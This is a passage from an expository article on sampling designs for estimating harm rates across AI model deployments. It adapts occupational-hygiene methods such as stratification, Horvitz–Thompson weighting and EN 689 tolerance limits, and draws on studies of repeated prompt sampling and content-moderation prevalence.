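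Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had no failure in five responses, 790 (16.0%) produced at least one failure in the second run. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) did. Between runs, the overall rate of unsafe responses rose only from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and stayed at 0.63% for Gemma. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail.

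Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a statistical model on the five-response results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The table shows the number of hidden failures in the top tenth of each ranking, relative to the number expected in a random tenth.

| Basis of the ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark labels, such as risk category | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Simple text features, such as length and keywords | 2.48 | 1.12 |
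| Embeddings | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Embeddings and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |

Embeddings did better than the benchmark's labels for both models. The method in the last row just counts failures among a prompt's nearest neighbours, with no trained model, and did nearly as well as the best of the others. Simple text features worked for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma.

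These results are compatible with the rewriting experiment. Text similarity can indicate that a set of prompts has higher or lower odds of failure, but it doesn't determine the rate of any one prompt. In the top tenth of the best Qwen ranking, 40.8% of prompts had a hidden failure, compared with 16.0% overall, but the other 59% didn't fail once in 150 responses. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth. Text is useful for deciding where to look first, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that all prompts in a cluster of similar texts have the same harm rate.

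The alternative is to group by behaviour. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) describes each test task by which of 18 language models fail it, and clusters tasks with similar patterns of failure. It used 2,664 tasks, mostly in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and formed clusters from the 1,253 that at least one leading model failed. Grouping these by text alone left 45% of them outside any cluster. Grouping them mainly by failure pattern, with a little weight on text, left out only 3%, and most of the resulting clusters combined tasks from different benchmarks.

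Saban also tested whether the clusters were useful for a model not used to form them. For each of the 18 models, he formed clusters from the other 17, then tried to rank the remaining model's weaknesses from a small sample of tasks. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one. Spreading the tasks over benchmarks gave 0.64, and choosing them at random gave 0.34. With 100 tasks, the clusters no longer did better than benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.76.

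The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because the "weaknesses" were failure rates in those same clusters. Over half of the entries in the table of passes and failures were missing, and Saban filled them with each model's average. As a result, tasks from three benchmarks got identical values for 12 of the models, which may have caused some of those tasks to be clustered together. The method has not been tested in a comparable way on harm rates, although Saban applied it to 630 records of attacks on AI agents.

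For the invented company, a similar approach would describe each deployment by its rates of several kinds of harm, such as bad financial advice and leaks of private data. Deployments with matching rates may share a cause. But the company has these rates only for deployments it has measured, so it needs to group the rest by visible features that serve as proxies for behaviour.

### A procedure for forming groups

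The following steps combine the hygienists' repeated measurements with the kind of prediction that Broadwater and Broadwater used.

1. Draw a random pilot of members.
2. Measure each pilot member repeatedly, with the model, settings and grader fixed.
3. Fit a statistical model that separates real differences between members from chance.
4. Find features, visible for every member, that predict the measured rates.
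5. Cut the groups along those features.
6. Measure fresh members of each group and check how much they still differ.
7. Assign the remaining members by their features.

Suppose the company runs a pilot, drawing 40 of its 400 deployments at random and grading 2,000 conversations from each, for a total of 80,000. The pilot should include about four of the 40 high-rate deployments, but there is a 7% chance that it includes one or none, which would leave the company with almost no high-rate deployments to learn from.

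Sampling 2,000 conversations from each deployment is enough to tell low-rate deployments from high-rate ones. A low-rate deployment produces 0.2 harmful conversations on average, and a high-rate one produces 10. Only about one low-rate deployment in 900 would show three or more, and only about one high-rate deployment in 360 would show fewer than three. With only 100 conversations each, as in the earlier example, most high-rate deployments would show no harmful conversations.

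The settings need to stay fixed because they affect the failure rate. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave a model the same prompts 100 times each at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature one. If customers choose their own temperature, the company should measure each deployment at its own temperature and record that temperature as a feature.

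For the third step, one convenient choice is the *beta-binomial* model. It assumes that the members' harm rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between zero and one with two parameters, a and b, and that the harmful conversations from each member follow a binomial distribution with that member's rate. The average rate is a / (a + b). A member with x harmful conversations out of n gets the estimate

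(a + x) / (a + b + n),

which pulls its observed rate x/n toward the average of all members. The pull is strong when n is small and weak when n is large.

For the invented company, a curve with the true mean and variance has a = 0.16 and b = 272. A pilot deployment with no harmful conversations then gets an estimate of 0.007% instead of an implausible zero, and one with 10 gets 0.45% instead of 0.5%. About six of the 36 low-rate deployments will have one harmful conversation by chance, and their estimate will be 0.05%, five times their true rate. The company could instead use the logit model described for hygiene data, which makes it easier to add features. Both models assume a smooth curve, so the company should still plot the counts.

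The results from Broadwater and Broadwater allow a rough check of the beta-binomial model on real prompts. If every prompt had the same 7.5% failure rate on Qwen, about 1,840 would have failed at least once in five responses. Only 771 did, so rates must differ widely between prompts. A beta-binomial model that matches those five-response results predicts that about 1,460 prompts will fail at least once in 150 responses, and 1,554 did. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts about 210, and the actual number was 290.

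Both predictions are too low, Gemma's by more than a quarter. There may be more prompts with small but real failure rates than a beta curve allows. Grading errors could also contribute, because one wrong verdict in 150 is enough to count a prompt as failing.

### Finding features and cutting the groups

The company next needs features that it can observe in all 400 deployments, including the 360 outside the pilot. Candidates include the tools the model can use, the customer's instructions, the subjects users raise and the length of their conversations. There is some evidence that such features affect the harm rate. Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with and without a short safety instruction. The instruction reduced the share of unsafe responses from 6.2% to 0.6%. A customer's instructions can therefore change the harm rate about tenfold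 while the model and the users' requests stay the same.

Subject matter can also be informative, at least about average rates. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health had higher rates of the patterns they studied than technical conversations did. Rates also tended to rise with signs that the user was vulnerable. These associations in observed data are enough for sorting members into groups, but they don't show what causes the harm.

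The danger in this step is that the high-rate pilot members may have a feature in common by chance. If the company examines 50 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each present in half of its deployments, it should expect about three to be present in all four high-rate pilot members. A short list of features with a plausible connection to the harm is safer than a long one.

Suppose the company finds that an unchecked refund tool predicts the high rate. Across all 400 deployments, 50 have the tool, and those 50 include 36 of the worst 40. The split looks like this:

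| Group | Deployments | High-rate deployments | Mean harm rate | Between-member variance (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 40 | 0.059% | 1.38 |
| With the unchecked tool | 50 | 36 | 0.36% | 3.08 |
| Without it | 350 | 4 | 0.016% | 0.17 |

Splitting on this feature reduces the average variance within groups from 1.38 to 0.54, and the mean rate in one group is 23 times that in the other. But the 50 deployments with the tool differ more among themselves than the original 400 did, because their mix of 36 high rates and 14 low ones is closer to even. They are a good place to look for harm but don't yet form an exposure group. The company should look for a second feature among them, such as a cap on the size of refunds, and split them again.

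How finely to divide the groups depends on the decision. The hygienists' two-fold standard would be very hard to meet for harm rates, which can differ by factors of thousands between prompts. The company gains nothing by separating a group with a 0.3% harm rate from one with a 0.6% rate if it would apply the same safeguards to both.

The company then measures deployments that were not in the pilot. Suppose it draws 10 from each group and again reads 2,000 conversations per deployment. Among those with the refund tool, about seven will have the high rate and three the low one, so the remaining mixture will be obvious. In the other group, there is an 89% chance that none of the four high-rate deployments will be among the 10, and the group will then look uniform when it isn't. A check of this size can therefore reveal a badly mixed group but can't rule out exceptions.

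Finally, the company assigns each unmeasured deployment to a group by its features. It can do this for a new customer on the day the customer signs up, before there are any conversations. If a deployment's features are unlike any in the pilot, the company should measure it directly, since no group's results would give a reliable estimate.

With only 400 deployments, the company could more simply use the same 80,000 conversations to read 200 from every deployment, and flag any deployment that produced a harmful one. On average this would flag 25 of the worst 40 deployments and seven of the others, and the company wouldn't have to find any features. Grouping is more useful when there are too many members to measure each one, as with millions of users, or when new ones keep arriving.

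### Testing groups on fresh data

Groups formed from measured outcomes look better than they are if the evaluator judges them on the same measurements. Suppose that all 400 deployments had the same harm rate, 0.059%, and an evaluator read 2,000 conversations from each. By chance, some would have no harmful conversations and others would have four. If the evaluator called the tenth with the most harmful conversations a "high-risk group", its observed rate would be about 0.17%, against 0.05% for the rest. This more than three-fold gap would be due entirely to chance.

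The remedy is *sample splitting*, which means forming the groups on one part of the data and judging them on another. An evaluator can split the conversations, using half of each deployment's to form the groups and the other half to estimate their rates. In the example with identical deployments, both groups' estimated rates would then be about 0.059%. Splitting conversations gives an unbiased rate for the members already measured, but it doesn't show whether a feature will predict harm in other members. To test that, the evaluator has to split the members, choosing features on some deployments and testing them on the rest.

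Broadwater and Broadwater did both, and their 150 responses per prompt came from a separate run instead of adding to the first five. The Gemma results show why new responses were needed. Of the 84 prompts that failed in the first run, 8 did not fail once in 150 new tries. An evaluator who used only the first five responses would have recorded a failure rate of at least 20% for each of those eight.

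They also divided the prompts into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four. They kept prompts with the same intent in the same part, because near-copies in both the training and scoring data would make prediction too easy. In a separate test, Angell and colleagues randomly split their 7,725 rewrites, using 30% to make predictions and 70% to check them, and predicted the highest harm probability among unseen prompts quite accurately. But a random split leaves versions of almost every original query on both sides, so the test supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests more than about new requests.

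Splitting does not protect against trying many methods and reporting the best. Broadwater and Broadwater compared 17 rankings on the same second run, so the true advantage of the top-scoring ranking is probably a little smaller than it appears. They describe the comparison between sets of features as exploratory. The evidence was also much weaker where failures were rarer. Among 277 StrongREJECT prompts that had passed the first five tries without the safety instruction, the top tenth of the ranking contained only three of the 21 hidden failures, while a random tenth would contain about two.

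Splitting also leaves a small pilot with too little data for finding features. If the company divides its 40 pilot deployments into five parts, it learns features from 32 at a time, of which about three have the high rate. Any feature it finds is little more than a guess until the company measures new deployments that have it.

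## Which members of a group should be sampled, and how many?

After sorting its deployments into groups, the company has to decide which ones to measure and how many conversations to read from each. If it picks the deployments that look most dangerous, it may find serious harm quickly, but it won't learn how common that harm is. Picking at random lets it estimate how common harm is, but it will spend most of its reading on deployments with almost no harm. Survey statisticians have designs between these extremes, in which they give some members a higher chance of selection than others and then correct for the difference with weights.

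### Picking the worst worker or drawing at random

In its *Occupational Exposure Sampling Strategy Manual* (1977), NIOSH preferred to start with the "maximum risk employee", the person whom a competent observer believes to be most exposed. This is usually whoever works closest to the source, such as the operator of a grinder, but air currents and personal habits matter too. A worker who lifts metal parts out of a solvent tank without letting them drain will breathe more solvent than a careful colleague. Starting with this employee saves money because the employer doesn't have to begin by measuring people with lower expected exposures.

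NIOSH used random sampling only when nobody could identify the employee with the highest exposure with reasonable certainty. The goal was then to sample enough workers to probably include at least one with high exposure. If the top 10% count as highly exposed, the chance that n random draws miss all of them is 0.9ⁿ. That is 10.9% for 21 draws and 9.8% for 22, so 22 draws are needed for 90% confidence of including at least one. For large groups, this number barely depends on group size, but a group of 50 needs only 18 draws.

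Both rules were a first screen. Under the regulations proposed at the time, if a reading reached the "action level", a warning threshold below the legal limit, the employer had to identify and measure everyone whose exposure might be that high.

An evaluator could apply the random rule to the 400 deployments, but a high harm rate is harder to recognise than a high dust reading. A draw of 22 deployments has a 90% chance of including at least one of the 40 with a high rate. If the evaluator reads only 100 conversations from each deployment drawn, the chance of seeing any harm from a high-rate deployment is about 59%. With 2,000 from each, it is close to 90%. The sample would still contain only about two high-rate deployments on average, which is enough to warn that some exist but too few for a good estimate of how many.

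The conclusions also depend on how the evaluator chose the deployments:

| Design | How the evaluator chooses | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Judged worst case | An expert picks the deployments that look most dangerous | Harm exists in those deployments. If they show none, this is reassuring about the rest only if the expert picked well |
| Simple random | Every deployment has the same chance | Estimates of the mean and of the share of deployments above any given rate |
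| Stratified | A separate random sample from each group | The same estimates, plus one for each group |
| Two-stage | Random deployments, then random conversations from each | The mean, and differences between deployments if there are enough conversations from each |
| Probability proportional to size | A deployment's chance rises with its traffic or predicted risk | The same estimates as a simple random sample, after weighting |

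Weighting can't turn the expert's choice into an estimate for the whole group, because the deployments the expert passed over had no chance of selection. Experts also can't reliably tell who is most exposed, as hygienists found.

### Weights that undo unequal selection

Suppose the company reads 44,000 conversations from the 40 high-rate deployments and 56,000 from the other 360. It should find about 220 harmful conversations in the first set and five or six in the second. The raw share of harmful conversations is then 0.23%, nearly four times the true mean of 0.059%, because the company read more conversations per deployment where harm was common.

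The correction uses each conversation's *inclusion probability* π, its chance of ending up in the sample. The high-rate deployments handled 400,000 conversations, each of which had an 11% chance of being sampled, so each sampled conversation represents about nine. The other deployments handled 3.6 million, each with a 1.6% chance, so each sampled conversation represents about 64. Multiplying the harmful conversations in the sample by these weights gives about 2,000 + 360 = 2,360, which is again 0.059% of the 4 million conversations.

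This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of conversations in the population, the sum runs over the sample, and yᵢ is 1 if conversation i is harmful and 0 if not. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of N:

estimate = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ).

The two estimates agree in the example because the weights add up to exactly 4 million. In other designs, the sum of the weights varies from sample to sample. If every sampled conversation were harmful, the Hájek estimate would be 100%, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimate might be 80% or 120%. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) explain in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* that the Hájek estimate has a small bias but a much lower variance when the inclusion probabilities are very unequal.

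Suppose the company draws k deployments with probability proportional to their traffic, then reads m conversations from each. A deployment with ten times the traffic is ten times as likely to be drawn, but each of its conversations is only a tenth as likely to be among the m. Every conversation therefore has the same overall chance of being read, and the share of harmful conversations in the sample estimates the mean harm rate without weights. The company still needs weights to estimate the share of *deployments* above a given harm rate, because busier deployments were more likely to be drawn.

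### Dividing 100,000 conversations between two groups

Suppose that the company can afford to grade 100,000 conversations and, for the moment, that it knows which 40 deployments have the high rate. With a simple random sample of n conversations, the variance of the estimated mean is

p(1 − p)/n,

where p is the mean harm rate. With a stratified sample, it is

Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h,

where W_h is group h's share of all conversations, p_h is its harm rate, and n_h is the number of conversations read from it. (Both formulas ignore a small correction for having read 2.5% of all traffic.)

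The simplest way to divide the reading is *proportional allocation*, in which each group gets the same share of the reading as it has of the traffic. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the lowest variance for a fixed total:

n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_g S_g, with S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

S_h is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome within the group, so a group gets more reading if it is larger or if its outcomes vary more. The 360 deployments have nine times the traffic of the 40, but S_h is about seven times as high among the 40, so the reading splits roughly nine to seven in favor of the 360.

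| Allocation | Read from the 40 | Read from the 360 | Standard error of the mean | Variance against simple random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 10,000 | about 90,000 | 0.0077% | (baseline) |
| Proportional | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.0077% | 0.4% lower |
| Neyman | 44,000 | 56,000 | 0.0051% | 56% lower |

Proportional allocation barely helps because it removes only the variance between the groups. Harm is so rare in both groups that nearly all the variance is within them. Neyman allocation reduces this variance by sampling the more variable group at a higher rate. A simple random sample would need about 229,000 conversations to match its precision.

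In practice the company doesn't know which deployments are the 40. It only has the groups from its pilot: 50 deployments with the unchecked refund tool and 350 without it. Neyman allocation would give 41% of the reading to the 50 and reduce the variance by 42%, so the company would keep most of the gain even with imperfect groups. It also has to guess each group's harm rate beforehand. A wrong guess can increase the variance, though it doesn't bias the estimate. If the company knew the 40 and put 90% of its reading into them, the variance would be 47% higher than with a simple random sample, because it would have read too little from the 360.

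Content moderation raises a similar problem. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) considers how platforms could report recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that their moderation catches. To estimate recall, a platform has to know how many posts break the rules. Such posts are rare, so a platform using a simple random sample would have to label a lot of posts to find out. In simulations, stratifying posts with a trained classifier meant much less labelling was needed.

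An allocation that is good for estimating the mean can still be poor for estimating the tail. If each of the 40 high-rate deployments had a tenth as much traffic as each other deployment, Neyman allocation would give the 40 only 7% of the reading, about 180 conversations each. The 95th percentile would still depend on these deployments, but about 40% of them would show no harm in the conversations read. To estimate that percentile, the company has to find out how many deployments have a high rate, which a more precise average doesn't reveal.

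### More deployments or more conversations from each

If the company measures k randomly drawn deployments and reads m conversations from each, the variance of the estimated mean is

between-member variance / k + within-member variance / (k × m).

These variances are on the plain scale of harm rates, not the log scale that hygienists use. Sampling more conversations from each deployment reduces only the second term, while sampling more deployments reduces both.

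The same result can be written as a *design effect*, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of k × m independent conversations:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the between-member variance divided by the sum of the two variances. It measures how much more alike two conversations from one deployment are than two from different deployments. In the invented company, ρ is only 0.0037 because even the worst deployments are harmless 99.5% of the time. But a small ρ still matters when m is large. The table shows different ways of dividing 100,000 conversations at a bigger company, which has a million customers in the same nine-to-one mix.

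| Deployments (k) | Conversations from each (m) | Standard error of the mean | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.0077% | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.0083% | 1.2 |
| 400 | 250 | 0.0106% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.0222% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0471% | 37.6 |

With ten deployments, the standard error is nearly as large as the mean. The smaller company can avoid much of this problem by measuring all 400 of its deployments. The first term of the variance is then zero, because chance no longer affects which deployments it measures.

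The table favours one conversation from each deployment, but that ignores the cost of adding a deployment, such as getting the customer's permission or copying its tools into a test environment. If adding a deployment costs c times as much as grading one conversation, the best number of conversations from each is

m = √(c × within-member variance / between-member variance).

In this example, the within-member variance is about 272 times the between-member variance. If c is 100, the best m is about 165, and the same budget covers 377 deployments.

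That design is again best only for estimating the mean. With 165 conversations each, 44% of the high-rate deployments in the sample would show no harm. If the company reads 2,000 from each, as in its pilot, it can distinguish high-rate deployments from the others, but it can sample only about 48 deployments, of which about five will have the high rate. Estimating the tail requires many deployments, to find enough with the high rate, and many conversations from each, to recognise them.

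To plan any of this, the company needs to estimate the two variances, which takes more data than estimating the mean. In *Accuracy and precision of variance components in occupational posture recordings*, Liv, Mathiassen and Svendsen (2012) took recordings of 23 car mechanics' arm positions over four full shifts each and simulated smaller surveys from them. For one measure, the percentage of time that a mechanic's arm was above shoulder height, the full data gave a between-worker variance of 3.0. In simulated surveys of ten mechanics, with two hours of scattered minutes from each, 90% of the estimates of this variance fell between 0 and 8.3.

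The timing of the measurements also matters. When Liv and colleagues sampled the same two hours as two one-hour blocks on different days, the estimated variance between days averaged about five times its true value. Neighbouring minutes tend to involve the same task, so an hour of overhead work made the whole day look unusual. An evaluator who reads 200 conversations from a single afternoon could make the same mistake if, for instance, a delivery failure had made many customers angry that afternoon. It's safer to draw each deployment's conversations at random from the whole period.

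### Prompts, responses and runs that aren't independent

The design effect also applies to test prompts, because benchmark writers often produce many of them from a few templates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) assumes a correlation of 0.1 within each family of prompts, which gives a design effect of 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25. With families of 25, a benchmark of 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Developers rarely publish the correlation outsiders would need to calculate this.

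Repeated responses to the same prompt cause a similar problem, and a report can be unclear about whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that for four of them, or 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%), the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, so their risk depends on the rate per response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, which gives a rate per response between 0.24% and 1.2%.

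Attempts to break a model's safeguards are even less independent when each one builds on the last. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each after seeing the previous answer, Kaur counts them all as one trial. For a second trial, someone has to start again without using anything learned in the first. Separate runs also stop being independent if AI agents in one run can send messages to agents in another.

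### Sampling by predicted risk at Pinterest

Pinterest uses probability-proportional-to-size sampling every day to estimate what share of that day's views went to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for over a year. The system samples items of content, and an item with a thousand views counts a thousand times as much toward that share as an item with one.

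Each item gets a sampling weight

w = Cᵛ × (sᵞ + ε),

where C is its number of views that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. Pinterest sets both exponents, ν and γ, to 1, so an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, and an item without a score gets a stand-in such as the day's median. This means that new content, which the safety models may not have scored yet, can still enter the sample.

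To draw the sample, a program gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, so they are more likely to be kept. The program needs only one pass through the data, which matters when there are tens of millions of items.

A language model, which Pinterest checks against human reviewers, then labels each sampled item as violating or not. The estimate is

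Σ (C × Y/p) / Σ (C/p),

where Y is 1 for a violating item and p is the item's share of the total sampling weight. This works like the Hájek estimator but allows for drawing the same item twice. Dividing by p removes the effect of the risk score on the estimate. An inaccurate score therefore makes the result less precise without making it wrong on average. When Dobi and colleagues simulated scores that had gone out of date, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval widened by 27% to 63%.

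In typical setups, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area and can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. Sampling by both views and risk score, rather than by views alone, multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether violations are as rare as the harms that AI developers worry about.

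It is possible to lean too heavily on the risk score. In a simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of about 0.5%, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 4 filled a fifth of the sample with violating items, yet made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. With so high an exponent, a violating item with a low score almost never enters the sample, but when one does, it gets an enormous weight. A few such items then determine the whole estimate. Dobi and colleagues track this with the effective sample size,

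(Σ a)² / Σ a²,

where a is each item's weight in the estimate, C/p. At γ = 4, the 10,000 labels were worth only about 100. They recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violating items.

The invented company could sample deployments in the same way, weighting each by its traffic times its predicted risk. It could also reuse one sample for many breakdowns, as Pinterest does. Pinterest stores each sampled item's views by country, content age and part of the site, so it can estimate a rate for any of these segments without a new sample. If the company later found a better feature for grouping its deployments, it could regroup the conversations it had already graded, though the estimate for a group with few of them would be rough. Pinterest's design doesn't yet measure the share of users who saw something harmful. To measure that, Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users and then their views,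 but leave this to future work.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A sample that finds many failures isn't necessarily good for estimating how common they are. Asgari and colleagues tested 13 sampling methods on 17 code classifiers fine-tuned to spot pieces of code that do the same thing, detect security flaws, or identify code that would be hard to maintain. They had the correct answer for every test input, so they could compare each method's estimate with the model's true accuracy. They drew samples of 50 to 800 inputs and repeated each draw 30 times.

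Every method except simple random sampling used a risk score, and the researchers tried seven kinds. Some measured how unsure the model was of its answer, and others measured how unusual the input was compared with the model's training data. The table gives results for 200 inputs, with the range across the seven scores.

| Task | Measure | Simple random | KCenterHT | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
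| Duplicate code | Error in estimated accuracy (points) | 2.5 | 1.9–2.3 | 4.9–5.9 |
| | Failures found | 41 | 39–42 | 63–88 |
| Hard-to-maintain code | Error in estimated accuracy (points) | 3.4 | 2.1–3.0 | 4.9–8.8 |
| | Failures found | 80 | 79–80 | 84–119 |
| Security flaws | Error in estimated accuracy (points) | 3.4 | 2.8–3.3 | 8.4–9.6 |
| | Failures found | 77 | 76–77 | 71–95 |

KCenterHT is a form of stratified sampling. It chooses points spread widely along the range of risk scores, assigns each input to the nearest point, and samples at random within each stratum. KCenterHT and a similar method, D²Strat, gave the most accurate estimates overall but found no more failures than simple random sampling. DeepEST chooses inputs one after another, partly by their similarity to those it has already picked. It found the most failures overall, closely followed by RHC-Sampling, but both gave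 poor estimates of accuracy.

The model's uncertainty was the most useful risk score for finding failures, while an input's unusualness was more useful for estimating accuracy. Several methods that had worked well on image classifiers estimated the accuracy of these code models no better than simple random sampling did.

The Balanced and Pivotal methods should give each input nearly the same chance of selection, so they should find about the same number of failures on average. But on security flaws, with the model's confidence as the risk score, Balanced found 90 and Pivotal only 60. The difference may come from a software error, so Pivotal's last place for estimation is weak evidence against the method itself.

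An evaluator who wants both a list of failures and a good estimate of the harm rate should therefore plan a separate sample for each. The ranking of methods is less likely to carry over to rare harms, since 16 of the 17 models failed on about a quarter or more of their inputs. At a harm rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 200 conversations has a 98% chance of containing no harm, and even a method that doubled the number of failures found would usually find none.

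## How is a group's upper tail estimated from a small sample?

Suppose the company measures six randomly chosen deployments from one of its groups, finds harm rates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.10%, and wants to know the group's 95th percentile. The highest of the six rates is a poor guess, because about 74% of the time (0.95⁶) all six draws come from below the 95th percentile. Hygienists have the same problem when they have only a few dust readings. They fit a curve to the readings, take the percentile from the curve, and add a margin that depends on how few readings they have.

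### Fitting a curve and adding a margin

Hygienists usually assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the readings follow a normal curve. The natural logarithms of the six rates, in percent, have a mean of −3.491 and a standard deviation of 0.816. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated 95th percentile is

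exp(−3.491 + 1.645 × 0.816) = 0.12%.

If the company kept drawing samples of six from a lognormal group, an estimate made this way would be too low about 56% of the time. An upper tolerance limit replaces 1.645 with a larger factor, K:

upper tolerance limit = exp(mean + K × standard deviation).

K depends on the percentile, the number of readings and the confidence the evaluator wants. At 70% confidence, the limit lies above the true 95th percentile in 70% of samples. The table shows the limits for the six deployments and for larger samples with the same mean and standard deviation.

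| Deployments measured | K, 70% confidence | Limit | K, 95% confidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.187 | 0.18% | 3.708 | 0.63% |
| 10 | 2.005 | 0.16% | 2.911 | 0.33% |
| 15 | 1.917 | 0.15% | 2.566 | 0.25% |

The factors come from the noncentral t distribution. BOHS's *Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2022), a guide by the British and Dutch hygiene societies, lists the 70% factors for nine to 15 readings. Its factor for nine readings is 2.035, and the same calculation gives 2.187 for six.

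A small sample can give a fair estimate of a group's mean and still be almost useless for ruling out a high upper tail. BOHS took 26 dust readings from the weaving sheds of a cotton mill, then picked seven of them at random. With seven readings instead of 26, the estimated mean hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.63 milligrams per cubic metre. The estimated 95th percentile rose from 1.38 to 1.77, and its upper limit at 95% confidence rose from 1.98 to 6.9.

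### Testing a group against a limit

The European standard EN 689 uses a tolerance limit as a pass-or-fail test. CEN, the European standards committee, confirmed the current text, *EN 689:2018+AC:2019* (2019), in February 2024. A hygienist compares the exposure of a group of workers with an occupational exposure limit, the maximum permitted concentration of a substance.

The test has two stages. A group passes the preliminary stage if three readings are all below 10% of the exposure limit, four are all below 15%, or five are all below 20%. It fails if any reading is above the exposure limit. If neither happens, the hygienist needs at least six readings in total and calculates the upper tolerance limit for the 95th percentile at 70% confidence. The group passes if this tolerance limit is below the exposure limit.

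The company would have to choose its own limit for harm. If it chose 0.2%, the six deployments would pass, since their tolerance limit at 70% confidence is 0.18%. They would fail if the company required 95% confidence. BOHS also uses 70%, and defends it as a balance between wrongly failing groups and wrongly passing them, as judged by what a very large sample would show. That balance suits a test that employers must repeat across many workplaces. A company deciding whether to release a model with severe possible harms might reasonably want more confidence and pay for more measurements.

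The margin affects many decisions. D'Errico, Houba and Kromhout (2021), in *Is the New EN689 a Better Standard to Test Compliance …?*, applied the 1995 and 2018 versions of the standard to 1,383 dust readings from 210 groups in the European minerals industry. The old statistical test had no margin and failed a group only if more than 5% of the area under the fitted curve was above the limit. It failed 36 groups (17%), and the new test, which includes the margin, failed 60 (29%). The 24 extra groups had an estimated 95th percentile below the limit, but too few readings or too much spread to be confident that the true value was also below it. The groups' true exposures are unknown, so the study can't show which of the 24 had a true 95th percentile above the limit.

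Three readings rarely settle the matter. Under the 2018 rules, 61% of the groups were still undecided after three readings, and 45% after five.

Both of these tests look at all of a group's readings together, so a few highly exposed workers can go unnoticed among many others. BOHS therefore adds an individual test when differences between workers make up at least 20% of the total variance. In the notation of the hygienists' model, it calculates

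H = [ln(limit) − (μ + 1.645 σ_W)] / σ_B.

The term in round brackets is the logarithm of a typical worker's own 95th percentile. H is therefore the number of between-worker standard deviations from that worker to one whose 95th percentile equals the limit. The share of a standard normal distribution above H estimates the share of workers who exceed the limit on more than 5% of their shifts, and the group passes if that share is below 20%. D'Errico and colleagues found that 42 of the 158 groups with repeated readings (27%) failed this test.

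The individual test is the closer model for AI because the share it measures is a share of people, but its 20% allowance would be too high. The invented company would pass even though 10% of its deployments have high harm rates.

### Exposure categories and prior knowledge

A pass or a fail says little about what to do next. AIHA instead sorts groups into five categories by their 95th percentile and attaches a response to each. Perkins, in *Implementing AIHA Strategy Using Statistical Tools*, sets them out as follows, with each row adding to the responses above it. (BOHS numbers the same categories from 1 to 5.)

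| Category | 95th percentile as a share of the exposure limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1% | None |
| 1 | 1–10% | Procedures, training and general hazard information |
| 2 | 10–50% | Information on the specific chemical, periodic monitoring |
| 3 | 50–100% | Required monitoring, inspections, medical checks |
| 4 | Above 100% | New controls, and monitoring to choose adequate respirators |

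With few readings, a hygienist can't be sure which category a group belongs in. *Bayesian decision analysis* gives a probability for each category. The analyst begins with a *prior*, which assigns weights to possible pairs of geometric mean and geometric standard deviation. These weights reflect what hygienists know about workplaces in general. Each pair implies a 95th percentile and therefore a category. The analyst then shifts weight toward the pairs that would have made the observed readings likely, and adds up the final weights by category.

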